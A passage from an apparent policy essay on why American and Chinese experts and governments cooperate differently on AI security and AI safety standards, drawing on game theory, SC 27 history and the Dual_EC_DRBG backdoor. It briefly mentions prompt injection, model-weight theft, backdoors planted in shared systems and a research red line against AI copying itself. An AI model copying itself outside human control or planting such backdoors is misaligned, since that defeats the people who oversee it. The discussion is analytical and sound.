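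The generative AI project also shows that an international standard may do little to change national ones. In December 2025 an expert from Alibaba Cloud, whose staff work on the ISO/IEC document, presented a plan for a Chinese national standard on the same subject. It would borrow the international framework, but he expected the technical details to need such substantial changes for China that it would not count as an adoption of the ISO/IEC text. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish their version first. Countries can therefore cooperate on a safety standard in ISO and IEC and still end up with different rules, and the procedure does not prevent the same outcome for security standards.

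American and Chinese experts meet throughout JTC 1, the joint committee above both SC 27 and SC 42. China, the United States, Germany, South Korea, India and Japan all have experts in every JTC 1 working group, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025). Delegates from China, the United States, Britain, Russia and other countries attended JTC 1's plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, as SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* (2025) reported. It is therefore normal in information technology standards for Americans and Chinese to work together, and their doing so in SC 27 needs no explanation specific to security.

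### Experts and governments

One explanation for this pattern is that cooperation depends on who is negotiating. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) starts from a similar contrast in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*. She argues that technical experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards in international organisations.

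She attributes the difference to an organisation's members, the issues it works on, and the "games" its members play when they try to set standards there. An example shows why the games might matter. Two companies whose products need to connect may each prefer their own plug, but both would rather accept the other's than have no common plug. But two governments that disagree about what a chatbot may say on politics might both prefer no common standard to the other's.

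She compares experts working on technical subjects with governments working on ethical ones, so both the actors and the issues differ. Finding out which matters more here also requires cases of experts working on safety and governments working on security, which the table adds.

| | AI security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and companies | Americans and Chinese work together in SC 27, ETSI TC SAI and the WDTA | Americans and Chinese work together in SC 42 |
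| Governments | China absent from the 2023 guidelines; X.2211 still awaiting approval in October 2026 | The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which has no technical requirements |

Among experts and companies, whether the subject is security or safety makes no visible difference to whether rivals take part. On security, though, participation varies with who is involved. British officials and a Huawei employee could lead an ETSI group together, but the British government's own guidelines had no Chinese endorser. These cases fit a divide between experts and governments better than one between security and safety.

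Governments agreed on safety in the Bletchley Declaration, which appears to conflict with this reading. The declaration fits if governments find it easier to agree on general aims than on detailed rules. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single declaration.

A standard's subject may still matter in a way that the labels "security" and "safety" don't capture. Much of SC 42's work is technical, and the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that international bodies struggle with fairness in language models. Standards on controllability and fairness are both safety standards, but rivals would probably find it much harder to agree on fairness, even when only experts are negotiating. If so, von Ingersleben-Seip's distinction between technical and ethical issues would explain more than the one between security and safety.

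Experts and governments are also hard to separate in practice. A deputy director of China's internet regulator chairs TC260, which hosted the Kunming meeting, and one of the WDTA's lead authors worked for an American government agency. *European standardization in flux* (2026) examines how the EU wants private bodies to write detailed AI rules but uses tactics to keep control of those rules because they are politically charged. Expert committees may therefore cooperate easily only while governments see little at stake in their work. Cooperation on a security standard might become harder if the standard began to determine which companies could sell AI in a large market.

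## Does a state gain from securing its own systems whatever its rivals do?

A state nearly always gains from securing its own AI systems, even if its rivals leave theirs open to attack. When a health ministry controls who can change its chatbot's training data, it keeps out criminals and foreign spies, and it needs nobody's consent. The shared-interest explanation for security agreements starts from this fact. But a state that would protect itself anyway has little need for an agreement, and it may also want its rivals' systems to stay easy to break into.

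### Three games between two states

Game theory helps to distinguish these interests. In each game below, two states separately choose whether to act, and the numbers are each state's net gain or loss. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

In the self-protection game, a state that secures its systems gives up 2 and avoids 5 in damage from attacks, for a net gain of 3 whatever its rival does.

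In the restraint game, a state acts by giving up something profitable but dangerous, such as releasing a powerful model before anyone has tested it properly. A state that holds back loses 4, through lost sales and a lost lead, but makes both states safer, which is worth 3 to each. If both hold back, each gains 3 twice and loses 4, ending up with 2. If only one holds back, it ends up with −1 and its rival gets 3. Each state does better by defecting whatever its rival does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival holds back and 0 instead of −1 if the rival does not. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states defect and get 0 although both would have preferred 2.

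In the sharing game, a state has developed a strong defence, perhaps a reliable way to detect tampered models, and could give it to its rival. If it shares the defence, it gains 1 because its companies can deal more safely with the rival's companies, but it loses 4 because its spies can no longer access the rival's systems once the rival installs the defence. Sharing therefore leaves the state 3 worse off, again whatever the rival does.

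| Game | Both states act | Only state A acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Restraint | A 2, B 2 | A −1, B 3 | A 0, B 0 |
| Sharing a defence | A −3, B −3 | A −3, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

The sharing row leaves out what a defence is worth to the state that receives it. Suppose it is worth 5. Two states that exchange defences then gain 2 each, but each would gain more by receiving one without giving one in return. That makes sharing a prisoner's dilemma too. An agreement could help, but each side would have to check that the other had handed over its best defence rather than its second best.

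### What an agreement adds

The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), uses the term "regime" only for arrangements in which states give up independent decisions in favour of joint ones. States need no regime when each gets the outcome it wants by acting alone, as in the self-protection game. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), similarly separates cooperation, in which states adjust their policies to each other, from harmony, in which they don't need to.

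Where states do need joint decisions, Stein distinguishes collaboration from coordination. Collaboration solves problems like the restraint game and requires ways to monitor cheating and enforce compliance. Coordination solves problems in which states want to avoid the same bad outcome but could do so in several ways, like drivers choosing which side of the road to use. Coordination is self-enforcing, because a driver who ignores the convention immediately risks a crash.

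Repeated dealings can also sustain restraint without a formal agreement, since a state that cheats may lose its rival's cooperation later. Stein doubted that this would often work between states, because they fear for their survival and so can't count on dealing with each other indefinitely, and because the stakes are usually too high to risk being exploited.

On this theory, states should find it somewhat easier to agree on security standards than on safety standards. A treaty under which two states delay dangerous models needs inspections or a similar check, but a voluntary security baseline can work without them because a company that ignores it leaves its own systems exposed to attack.

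However, most of the safety standards compared so far don't require that kind of restraint. A hospital that tests its chatbot's advice on medicines protects its own patients, whatever hospitals in a rival country do. The risk management guidance from SC 42 therefore fits the self-protection game, which may help to explain why rivals could work on it together. Some security measures, though, mostly benefit other people. If attackers hijack a company's AI agents and use them against its neighbours, the company bears only part of the damage and may spend too little on preventing it. The games distinguish measures that benefit the adopter enough to justify the expense from those that don't, and security and safety each include both kinds.

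For security measures worth taking whatever other states do, an international agreement mainly gives buyers and suppliers a common reference. Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys its chatbot from a company in Texas. Without a shared text, the hospital writes its own list of security requirements, and the company has to meet a different list for every customer. A shared text lets both use the same definition of data poisoning and the same set of countermeasures. This saves money, but the hospital would have wanted protection anyway. If the text is only guidance, as ISO/IEC 27090 is, the hospital and the company also have to make its advice binding in their contract.

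A state can protect its ministries and power stations while the standards committee is still arguing over definitions, so it loses little if the text takes four years. The shared-interest explanation therefore fits slow agreement as well as fast agreement, and it can't account for speed on its own. Some theorists also suspect that agreements states reach easily tend to demand little of them.

States may also disagree over whose text becomes the common reference. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines international rules on broadcasting, satellite observation, the radio spectrum and telecommunications. It finds that states mostly faced disagreements over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, rather than prisoner's dilemmas. Each point on the frontier is an arrangement that can't be changed to benefit one state without making another worse off. The states'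 relative power largely decided which arrangement they adopted.

States formed no regime for broadcasting or satellite observation, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. They did form regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could decide alone who got what. Two transmitters on the same frequency jam each other, so even a powerful state needs its neighbours to keep to a plan. States have less need to agree on AI security, because China and the United States can each write a national standard without stopping the other's from working. Companies that sell in both countries pay for the duplication, so they have the strongest reason to want a single standard.

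Stein added in a note that a common standard may simply reflect harmonious interests, and gave the shared calendar as a possible example. If he is right, a published AI security standard is weak evidence that rivals have resolved a conflict, because they may have disagreed little about its contents.

### What rivals can afford to share

In the sharing game, a state gains by sharing a defence its rival already knows. It has no access left to lose, so its loss from sharing falls from 4 to 0, while the gain of 1 remains. States should therefore be willing to include defences their rivals already know in a common standard, but not new ones.

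Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, reach a similar conclusion. They consider four dangers of working with a rival:

- the work may advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- it may help the rival catch up
- it may expose sensitive information
- it may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system

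Bucknall and colleagues then apply this list to four areas of research. They judge protocols and methods of verifying claims about AI systems to be better suited to cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols, which include standards, are well suited because they record what all parties already know. But a more specific protocol can reveal more, and they warn that negotiations over protocols can become more political than other technical work.

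One of their examples is an AI security standard, although they discuss it as part of AI safety. It would protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. They think rivals could jointly develop specifications for secure hardware, ways to encrypt weights, and methods that let outsiders check a company's protections without seeing the weights. The rivals would share only high-level protocols, and each company would keep its actual security measures confidential. They cite ISO's work on cryptographic standards as a precedent, in which countries agreed on security frameworks but kept their own implementations secret.

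The same reasoning sometimes favours safety. Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals may have to reveal sensitive information to jointly evaluate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not to test whether it produces false or biased content. A shared test of a purely defensive security measure might reveal little, but security work is often closely related to knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

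Bucknall and colleagues did not test these judgements about risk against a record of agreements that succeeded or failed. They do mention that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the Americans gained a great deal from sharing, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. By the same reasoning, Washington might want Beijing to protect a very dangerous AI model from terrorists, even if American spies would like to copy it.

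Chinese and American views seem to overlap less on cybersecurity than on some other AI risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and experts, most of them from 2023 or later. It coded 430 passages by topic and graded how far the two countries' views overlapped. Among the risks, it found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on telling users too little about how a system works, but only moderate overlap on weak cybersecurity, bias and dangerous capabilities.

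Within cybersecurity, the United States and China both worried about theft of model weights, but had less common ground on the general security of the systems used to build and run AI. The grades are partly subjective, since two of the researchers settled disagreements by discussion. The American material also relied heavily on an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Similar language can also hide opposed interests. An American and a Chinese official may both want to stop the theft of weights, while each sees the other's intelligence service as the likely thief.

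### Dual_EC_DRBG, Simon and Speck

Two encryption disputes show what can happen when an intelligence agency helps write a security standard. Both involved the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and also breaks into foreign ones.

The earlier dispute concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. The NSA promoted it, an ISO/IEC standard included it in 2005, and NIST recommended it in 2006. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that anyone who knew a certain number linking the two points could work out the generator's internal state from a short stretch of its output, then predict every later number and the keys made from those numbers. To everyone else the output would look close to random. Shumow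 and Ferguson couldn't tell whether anyone knew the linking number.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately engineered the weakness, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. That month NIST advised against using the generator, which it later withdrew. In 2015 the American company Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewall software. Juniper had used the generator with its own choice of one point, and outside researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced that point. The intruder could then have decrypted traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private, and a design that gave one state secret access had made this easier.

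The sharing game leaves out the option of offering a defence with a hidden flaw. A state that does this can collect the gain of 1 without losing any of its access. If nobody notices, the state does better than it would by sharing honestly, which yields −3, or by keeping quiet, which yields 0. Other states can work this out too, so they have reason to distrust even an honest offer.

Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers that the NSA published in 2013 for small devices with little computing power, met with that distrust when the agency tried to add them to an ISO/IEC standard through SC 27. Experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere suspected that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them, and some cited Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA denied knowing of any such weakness and pointed to dozens of published analyses by outside cryptographers. It also offered to drop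 the weaker variants, but SC 27's experts cancelled the project in April 2018, although nobody had published a practical attack on the full ciphers by then.

Resistance to Simon and Speck came partly from American allies, and it arose in SC 27, the committee whose experience is supposed to make security standards easier to agree on. SC 27 rejected the ciphers, but later in 2018 a different committee included both in ISO/IEC standards for radio-frequency identification tags, such as those that track goods in warehouses.

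Most of the AI security standards discussed so far carry less risk of this kind. When ETSI tells a company to control who can alter its training data, any reader can see what the requirement does, and it has nowhere to hide a secret number. A standard is more likely to raise suspicion if it prescribes a particular algorithm for encrypting model weights or a particular detector for tampered models. Those are also the measures that could make a standard more demanding.

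Rivals have nevertheless come to rely on the same strong cipher. In 2000, NIST chose a Belgian design as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) after an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries spent years trying to break the candidates. AES is now the most widely used cipher of its type, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A strong public cipher makes foreign communications harder for American spies to read, but American banks and companies needed one too, and they couldn't have it without everyone else getting it. The loss of 4 in the sharing game is therefore not fixed. When rivals depend on the same technology, a state may gain more from a strong common defence than it loses in access.

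### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models over the previous months. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

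Three days earlier, the NSA had publicly urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies supported the call. Chinese organisations could read the warning too, and the more of them that upgrade, the fewer the NSA can hope to spy on. The simple sharing game would therefore have predicted that the NSA would stay silent. But the NSA had no way to warn every American bank without warning the rest of the world, and NIST's standards were already public. The government and the companies shared the known defence with everyone but kept the new knowledge about attacks to themselves.

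Protecting users was another reason to withhold it, besides rivalry. Security researchers often hold back the details of a flaw until users have had time to fix it, because criminals read their work too. Anthropic has been more open when the risk was lower. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it announced an attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, but the attack was theoretical and independent cryptographers considered it impractical, as Caputo and colleagues report. The companies may therefore have withheld the details in December mainly because people still depend on the affected cryptography.

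The government's role looks more competitive. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it's unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". The companies took a different view of slowing down, and their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

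China is choosing its own post-quantum standards. It launched an international competition in February 2025 and this September published 119 proposals for researchers anywhere to test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story. Researchers at a Finnish and a Chinese university compiled 556 security findings in the first two months. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to discover 63 of these and rated 25 of the 63 critical.

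All these proposals are experimental, so publishing their flaws doesn't endanger any system now in use. In both the American and Chinese examples, researchers openly discuss weaknesses in candidate systems, and secrecy applies only to systems that people already use. The Chinese contest also supports Krasner's point about power and choice. China wants protection from quantum computers as much as the United States does, but it hasn't settled for the American standards.

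### Security as advantage, safety as shared vulnerability

Some observers expect rivals to cooperate more readily on safety than on security. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay, the international relations graduate Yaqi Li argues that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability, while "security" implies a competitive advantage to be maximised. A badly designed model from San Francisco can harm users in Shanghai, and vice versa, so both countries gain from understanding how such models fail. Li sees the competitive meaning in recent American policy, including the renaming of government institutes and a July 2025 plan that directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

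Li's evidence for cooperation on safety comes from researchers. Scientists from China and Western countries have met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human control. An unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing has produced a joint glossary of AI terms. But Li says the two governments are not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. His examples add to the evidence that experts cooperate more easily than governments, but they don't show that governments would agree on a safety standard.

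Shared vulnerability isn't enough to produce agreement either. In the restraint game, both states would be safer if both held back, but each still has a reason to defect. Rivals also share vulnerabilities in security, not just in safety. AI developers in many countries build on the same open-source software, and Siddiqui and colleagues found a Tencent report that warned of flaws in such components. Such a flaw can expose American and Chinese companies at once, and both gain when somebody repairs it.

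The choice between "safety" and "security" probably matters less in Beijing than in Washington, since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Who speaks for the state on the subject may matter more. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. The agency also endorsed the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development. If it proposed a technical AI security standard in SC 27, Chinese experts would have at least as much reason for suspicion as the German and Japanese experts who opposed its Simon and Speck ciphers.

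## How much does the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards help?

One proposed reason for quick agreement on AI security is that it can build on the work of SC 27, the committee where the dispute over Simon and Speck took place, and its ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. The family does give drafters of an AI security standard a large head start, because they can leave ordinary security to existing documents. But this hasn't made SC 27 fast, and the family's best-known feature, its management system, was just as available to the people who wrote ISO/IEC 42001.

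### A committee, a vocabulary and a catalogue

SC 27 has five permanent working groups, covering security management (WG 1), cryptography (WG 2), evaluation and testing (WG 3), controls and services (WG 4), and identity and privacy (WG 5). A new project joins one of them, so nobody has to set up a committee or argue over who runs it. ISO/IEC 27090 went to WG 4, with a British expert as editor.

The leadership is stable too. BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* credits Edward Humphreys with leading the international work that turned a British standard into ISO/IEC 27001. In October 2024, SC 27 appointed him to run WG 1 until the end of 2027, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024). SC 27 also appoints liaisons to related committees, including SC 42 and the AI security group in the ITU's SG17.

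New documents can take their definitions from old ones. *Cybersecurity* (ISO/IEC TS 27103, 2026), a guide to using existing standards, adopts the terms of two earlier vocabularies and adds only two definitions, both taken from other SC 27 documents. The guide also incorporates national approaches. It sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) that NIST's cybersecurity framework had made familiar, and one annex draws on Japanese guidelines for company executives.

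The two standards that companies use most are ISO/IEC 27002 and ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27002 is a catalogue of controls, which are measures such as restricting access or keeping backups, with advice on each. ISO/IEC 27001, a management-system standard, requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, check whether they work and correct what doesn't. An annex lists the controls, of which the current edition has 93, according to *ISO 27001 history* on the company blog of 27kay. The organisation has to record which it uses and justify leaving any out. An outside auditor then checks all this and can issue a certificate.

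Suppose the hospital with the chatbot already has a certificate. It has listed its patient records, decided who may change them and arranged for backups. To cover the chatbot, it extends the same process to the training data and the model, and the auditor who already checks its access rules can check the new ones too.

### From a British code to an international standard

None of this existed in the early 1990s. In 1993 the British Department of Trade and Industry, BSI and seven large companies got together to write a code of practice, which became the standard BS 7799 in 1995. *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) describes this process using interviews with the people involved.

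Britain submitted the code to ISO and IEC in the summer of 1996, but the code narrowly lost the vote. Some of the countries that had supported the code used it anyway. Australia and New Zealand replaced the references to British law and published it as their own standard, and the Netherlands started certifying companies against it in early 1997.

The British tried again in October 1999, this time by the fast track, which lets national bodies vote on an existing standard without drafting a new one. ISO had created the procedure because the ordinary route could be very slow. Standardizing the programming language C++ that way took about nine years, according to ACCU's *Life in the Fast Lane*. The ballot on the British code closed in August 2000, and ISO and IEC published it with eight minor changes as ISO/IEC 17799 on 1 December, fourteen months after the process began.

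The text was approved this quickly without agreement among the large economies. Britain was the only G7 country to support it, according to CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit*, a trade press article. Canada, Germany and the United States each had a competing standard. The article gives no vote count and does not specify whether the other six voted against or abstained, and either is possible under the voting rules. If all six had voted no, eighteen votes in favour would have been enough to keep the opposition to a quarter of the total, and many small countries supported the text. South Africa, for example, was already basing its own code on BS 7799, as ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international information security standard* (2000) reported.

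SC Media's *ISO 17799* records the complaint that the fast track had also left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards. The article, by two security consultants, still welcomes the standard because the industry had lacked a common vocabulary and an agreed list of what to check.

Alicia Clay of NIST, who sat on the committee that edited the standard, told CIO that many national bodies would have been happy to publish the British code as a technical report, which carries less weight than a standard. The text contained only recommendations, so nobody could strictly comply with it. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) found that it lacked the detail needed to support certification.

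The reluctant countries then joined the work. By late 2002 the United States was strongly in favour of a major revision, which a German and a British expert were editing together. CIO described the American attitude as resignation. Clay took no side, but said the United States worked on the text so that any result would be "something U.S. business can live with".

Germany's federal information security agency (also called BSI) had a much more detailed alternative, IT-Grundschutz, with extensive catalogues of measures. It never won out over the ISO/IEC standard. *BSI IT Grundshutz* (2008), a post on an industrial security blog, calls a manual of that kind a poor basis for standardisation. Countries with different systems probably found a general text easier to accept.

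ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005, basing it on a second part of BS 7799 that contained requirements, and later renumbered ISO/IEC 17799 as ISO/IEC 27002. Getting from the first meetings in Britain to an international standard that companies could be certified against took twelve years and included one lost vote and one contested vote. Any ease SC 27 now has in agreeing on security management comes from that work, so it isn't evidence that the subject was always easy to agree on.

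### How quality auditors took over security

Arranging for auditors also took time. When Britain set up certification for BS 7799, it offered two routes. In the ordinary one, an accredited firm audited with its own employees. A stricter scheme called c:cure, which a minister launched in April 1998, required each auditor to pass a personal assessment in security. The government put £1 million into c:cure and expected the higher quality to attract customers.

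Few took part in the scheme. By November 1999 it had approved eleven auditors, four of them provisionally, and by July 2000 it had issued ten certificates. It closed that October. Silva and colleagues blame confusion between the two routes, the higher price of the stricter one, and the government's inability to make companies choose it. One consultant recalled an accreditation interview at which an auditor from the quality management field couldn't understand why he refused to name his clients, which his contract forbade him to do.

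At about the time of the international vote, TrainingZone reported that 40 British companies had a BS 7799 certificate, so most of them had probably used the ordinary route. GIAC, an organisation that certifies security professionals, lists six firms accredited to carry out the audits, including Lloyd's Register Quality Assurance and Bureau Veritas Quality International. These firms already certified companies under ISO 9000, the family of standards for quality management. The security auditors now available for AI therefore came partly from quality auditing, and AI safety can draw on that profession too.

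### What the United States and China already share

China adopted ISO/IEC 27001 as a national standard, GB/T 22080, in 2008 and later updated it to match the 2013 edition. In ISO's survey for 2022, China had more certificates than any other country. American companies hold certificates too, although in the early 2000s CIO could find only three American organisations certified to BS 7799. Chinese and American companies can now show customers that they have passed an audit against the same requirements.

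American and Chinese experts also maintain the family together. A Swedish expert leads the revision of ISO/IEC 27008, on how to assess security controls, with Chinese, British and American co-editors. A British expert leads the work on application security, with an American and a Chinese co-editor. Two Americans and a Chinese expert are editing a standard on a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

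At its plenaries in April and October 2024, SC 27 passed nearly all its resolutions unanimously. The United States, New Zealand, Canada and Ireland each opposed at least one, and China opposed none. Two of the disputes concerned a proposal to create a separate ISO/IEC subcommittee for consumer privacy, which would have taken work away from SC 27. The United States and New Zealand opposed SC 27's objection that the subject was too closely tied to its other projects. Such resolutions mostly appoint editors and set dates, so China's lack of opposition is weak evidence of how it would vote on a demanding text.

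Countries that share a management system standard can also add their own rules. China has adopted ISO/IEC 27001, but TC260 is still working on mandatory domestic AI security standards. Certification shows that companies in rival countries can follow the same process, but each company decides which risks to accept.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 leaves to older standards

ISO/IEC 27090 covers only threats specific to AI and assumes that the organisation already practises ordinary cybersecurity. An early clause discusses how information security applies to AI systems. According to ISO27001security, the main part spends about a page on each of at least a dozen kinds of attack, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life, and another covers AI versions of conventional attacks.

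This division leaves much less to write in ISO/IEC 27090. If a thief logs in with a nurse's stolen password and copies a hospital chatbot's model, the hospital needs better passwords and access rules, which ISO/IEC 27002 already covers. If an outsider with a legitimate account works out patients' details from thousands of ordinary questions, access rules won't help, because the outsider is allowed to ask. ISO/IEC 27090 must cover the second case but can leave most of the first to ISO/IEC 27002.

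Besides accidents, ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out insider threats, such as a disgruntled engineer who tampers with the training data. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 27001 should identify these threats in its general risk assessment. One that reads only ISO/IEC 27090 could prepare for model theft but neglect basic physical security, such as locking its server room.

ISO/IEC 27090 depends on earlier work from outside SC 27 as well as within it. It draws on four AI standards: SC 42's AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 5338 on the life cycle of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 38507 on how organisations govern their use of AI. SC 27 therefore relied a good deal on the field that is supposed to be slower to agree.

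### The committee's own timetables

In 2024, SC 27 set long schedules even for revising its own standards, where a ready-made base should help most if it speeds agreement. It approved ten revisions and amendments at its two plenaries that year. It gave nine of them 36 months, the longest track then available, and one 24 months.

It also extended eight projects by nine months each, according to the October resolutions and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024).

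| Project | Subject | Reason for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24760-4 | Identity management | More technical work |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Privacy management | ISO's central secretariat rejected the final draft |
| ISO/IEC 27024 | Government use of ISO/IEC 27001 | Discussions with ISO's editor over title and scope |
| ISO/IEC 27103 | Using existing standards | Change in the type of document |
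| ISO/IEC 27109 | Cybersecurity education | More technical work |
| ISO/IEC 27017 | Controls for cloud services | More technical work and coordination with the ITU |
| ISO/IEC 5181 | Data provenance | Consensus took longer than expected |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | AI and privacy | Unforeseen circumstances, since resolved |

Only one of the eight reasons mentions consensus, though "more technical work" might sometimes mean disagreement. Several of the others arise because the documents belong to a large system. A document that reuses other standards has to be consistent with them, and with ISO's rules on titles and document types. For example, the guide to existing standards is only 19 pages long, and its main change from the previous edition was to match the new edition of ISO/IEC 27002, yet it came out about five months after its original deadline.

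The revision of ISO/IEC 27017 is probably the closest parallel to writing an AI security standard. ISO/IEC 27017 applies the security controls in ISO/IEC 27002 to cloud services, much as an AI security standard has to apply established controls to models and training data. Even though SC 27 was revising an existing text, it moved the deadline from October 2025 to July 2026.

Experts can be scarce even in a long-established committee. In 2024, WG 1 dropped possible revisions of two other standards because too few people were willing to work on them. WG 4 dropped an idea that nobody had worked on for more than a year. ISO/IEC 27090 also took longer than planned. In October 2024, SC 27 still aimed to publish it by May 2025, but it appeared seventeen months after that date.

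The family may have helped despite these delays. It let the drafters of ISO/IEC 27090 leave out passwords, backups and the meaning of "integrity", and they might have taken much longer if they had needed to agree on those as well. Its effect on speed is harder to see, because there is no AI security standard from a committee without such a base to compare with ISO/IEC 27090.

### A template for safety too

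The management system at the centre of the family has never been specific to security. When ISO/IEC 27001 came out, Out-Law News' *ISO 27001* noted that companies already following ISO 9001, the quality standard, should find the new standard easier to adopt. ISO now prescribes a common structure for all management system standards, which covers, in order, the organisation's circumstances, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement.

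Even SC 27 doesn't control this structure. Its privacy management standard, ISO/IEC 27701, began as an extension of ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002. After ISO's central secretariat (ISO/CS) rejected the final draft of a new edition, SC 27 rewrote the scope so that an organisation could run a privacy management system without the security one. The resolutions give the reason as "Required by ISO/CS".

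SC 42 gave ISO/IEC 42001 the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, with the same sequence of clauses, an annex of controls, and the same requirement to record which controls the organisation applies. A company that has a security certificate can add AI management to its existing audits and internal reviews. SC 42 did not need SC 27's history to use this template, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 almost three years before ISO/IEC 27090.

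A familiar template seems to matter more for speed than whether the subject is security or safety. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, JTC 21's quality management standard, both describe how an organisation should run a process, and committees have been agreeing on such texts since the first quality standards. ISO/IEC 27090 and JTC 21's security draft had to describe particular attacks and what to do about them, which no template could supply. But JTC 21's risk management draft also describes a process and was no faster than the security draft, so a familiar template can't be enough by itself.

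SC 42 could copy the layout of a control annex, but not the practice behind the controls. 27kay describes the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001 as three decades of accumulated experience. Organisations had used access rules and backups for years before they had language models to protect. They have had far less time to learn which controls stop a chatbot from giving bad advice about medicines.

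## How much existing cybersecurity knowledge carries over to AI?

Security engineers carry their knowledge between committees, so it could speed up agreement even where SC 27 isn't in charge. EN 304 223, the European baseline for AI security, is a good test of this because ETSI wrote it, not SC 27. Much of its wording comes from British and American government advice on AI, which followed older advice on ordinary software. That older knowledge covers access, suppliers, logging and updates well, but it helps much less against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a language model reads.

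### Four versions of one text

The first version was NCSC and CISA's 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from eighteen countries endorsed. Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes contributed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The two agencies aligned the guidelines closely with the NCSC's existing guidance on software development and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework.

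The British technology department, DSIT, soon decided to turn the guidelines into a standard. In *The UK Government's Approach to the Cyber Security of AI*, a DSIT presentation to ETSI that February, Deacon (2024) set out a plan to write a code of practice from the guidelines, consult on it, and promote an international standard. The plan covered risks to AI systems but not risks from their use, so it excluded safety from the start.

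DSIT wrote the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) with the NCSC and consulted on it in the summer of 2024. The code reports that 80 per cent of respondents supported DSIT's plan and between 83 and 90 per cent supported each principle. DSIT then submitted the code to ETSI, whose committee TC SAI turned it into TS 104 223 and later EN 304 223.

One provision, on what a developer should record about a model, shows how little the text changed along the way.

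| Version | Who acts | Force | What the documentation covers | Cryptographic hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | "You" | Advice | Seven items | One of the seven |
| UK code | Developers | "Should" | The other six, in the same order | Separate requirement ("shall") |
| TS 104 223 | Developers | "Should" | The same six | Separate requirement ("shall") |
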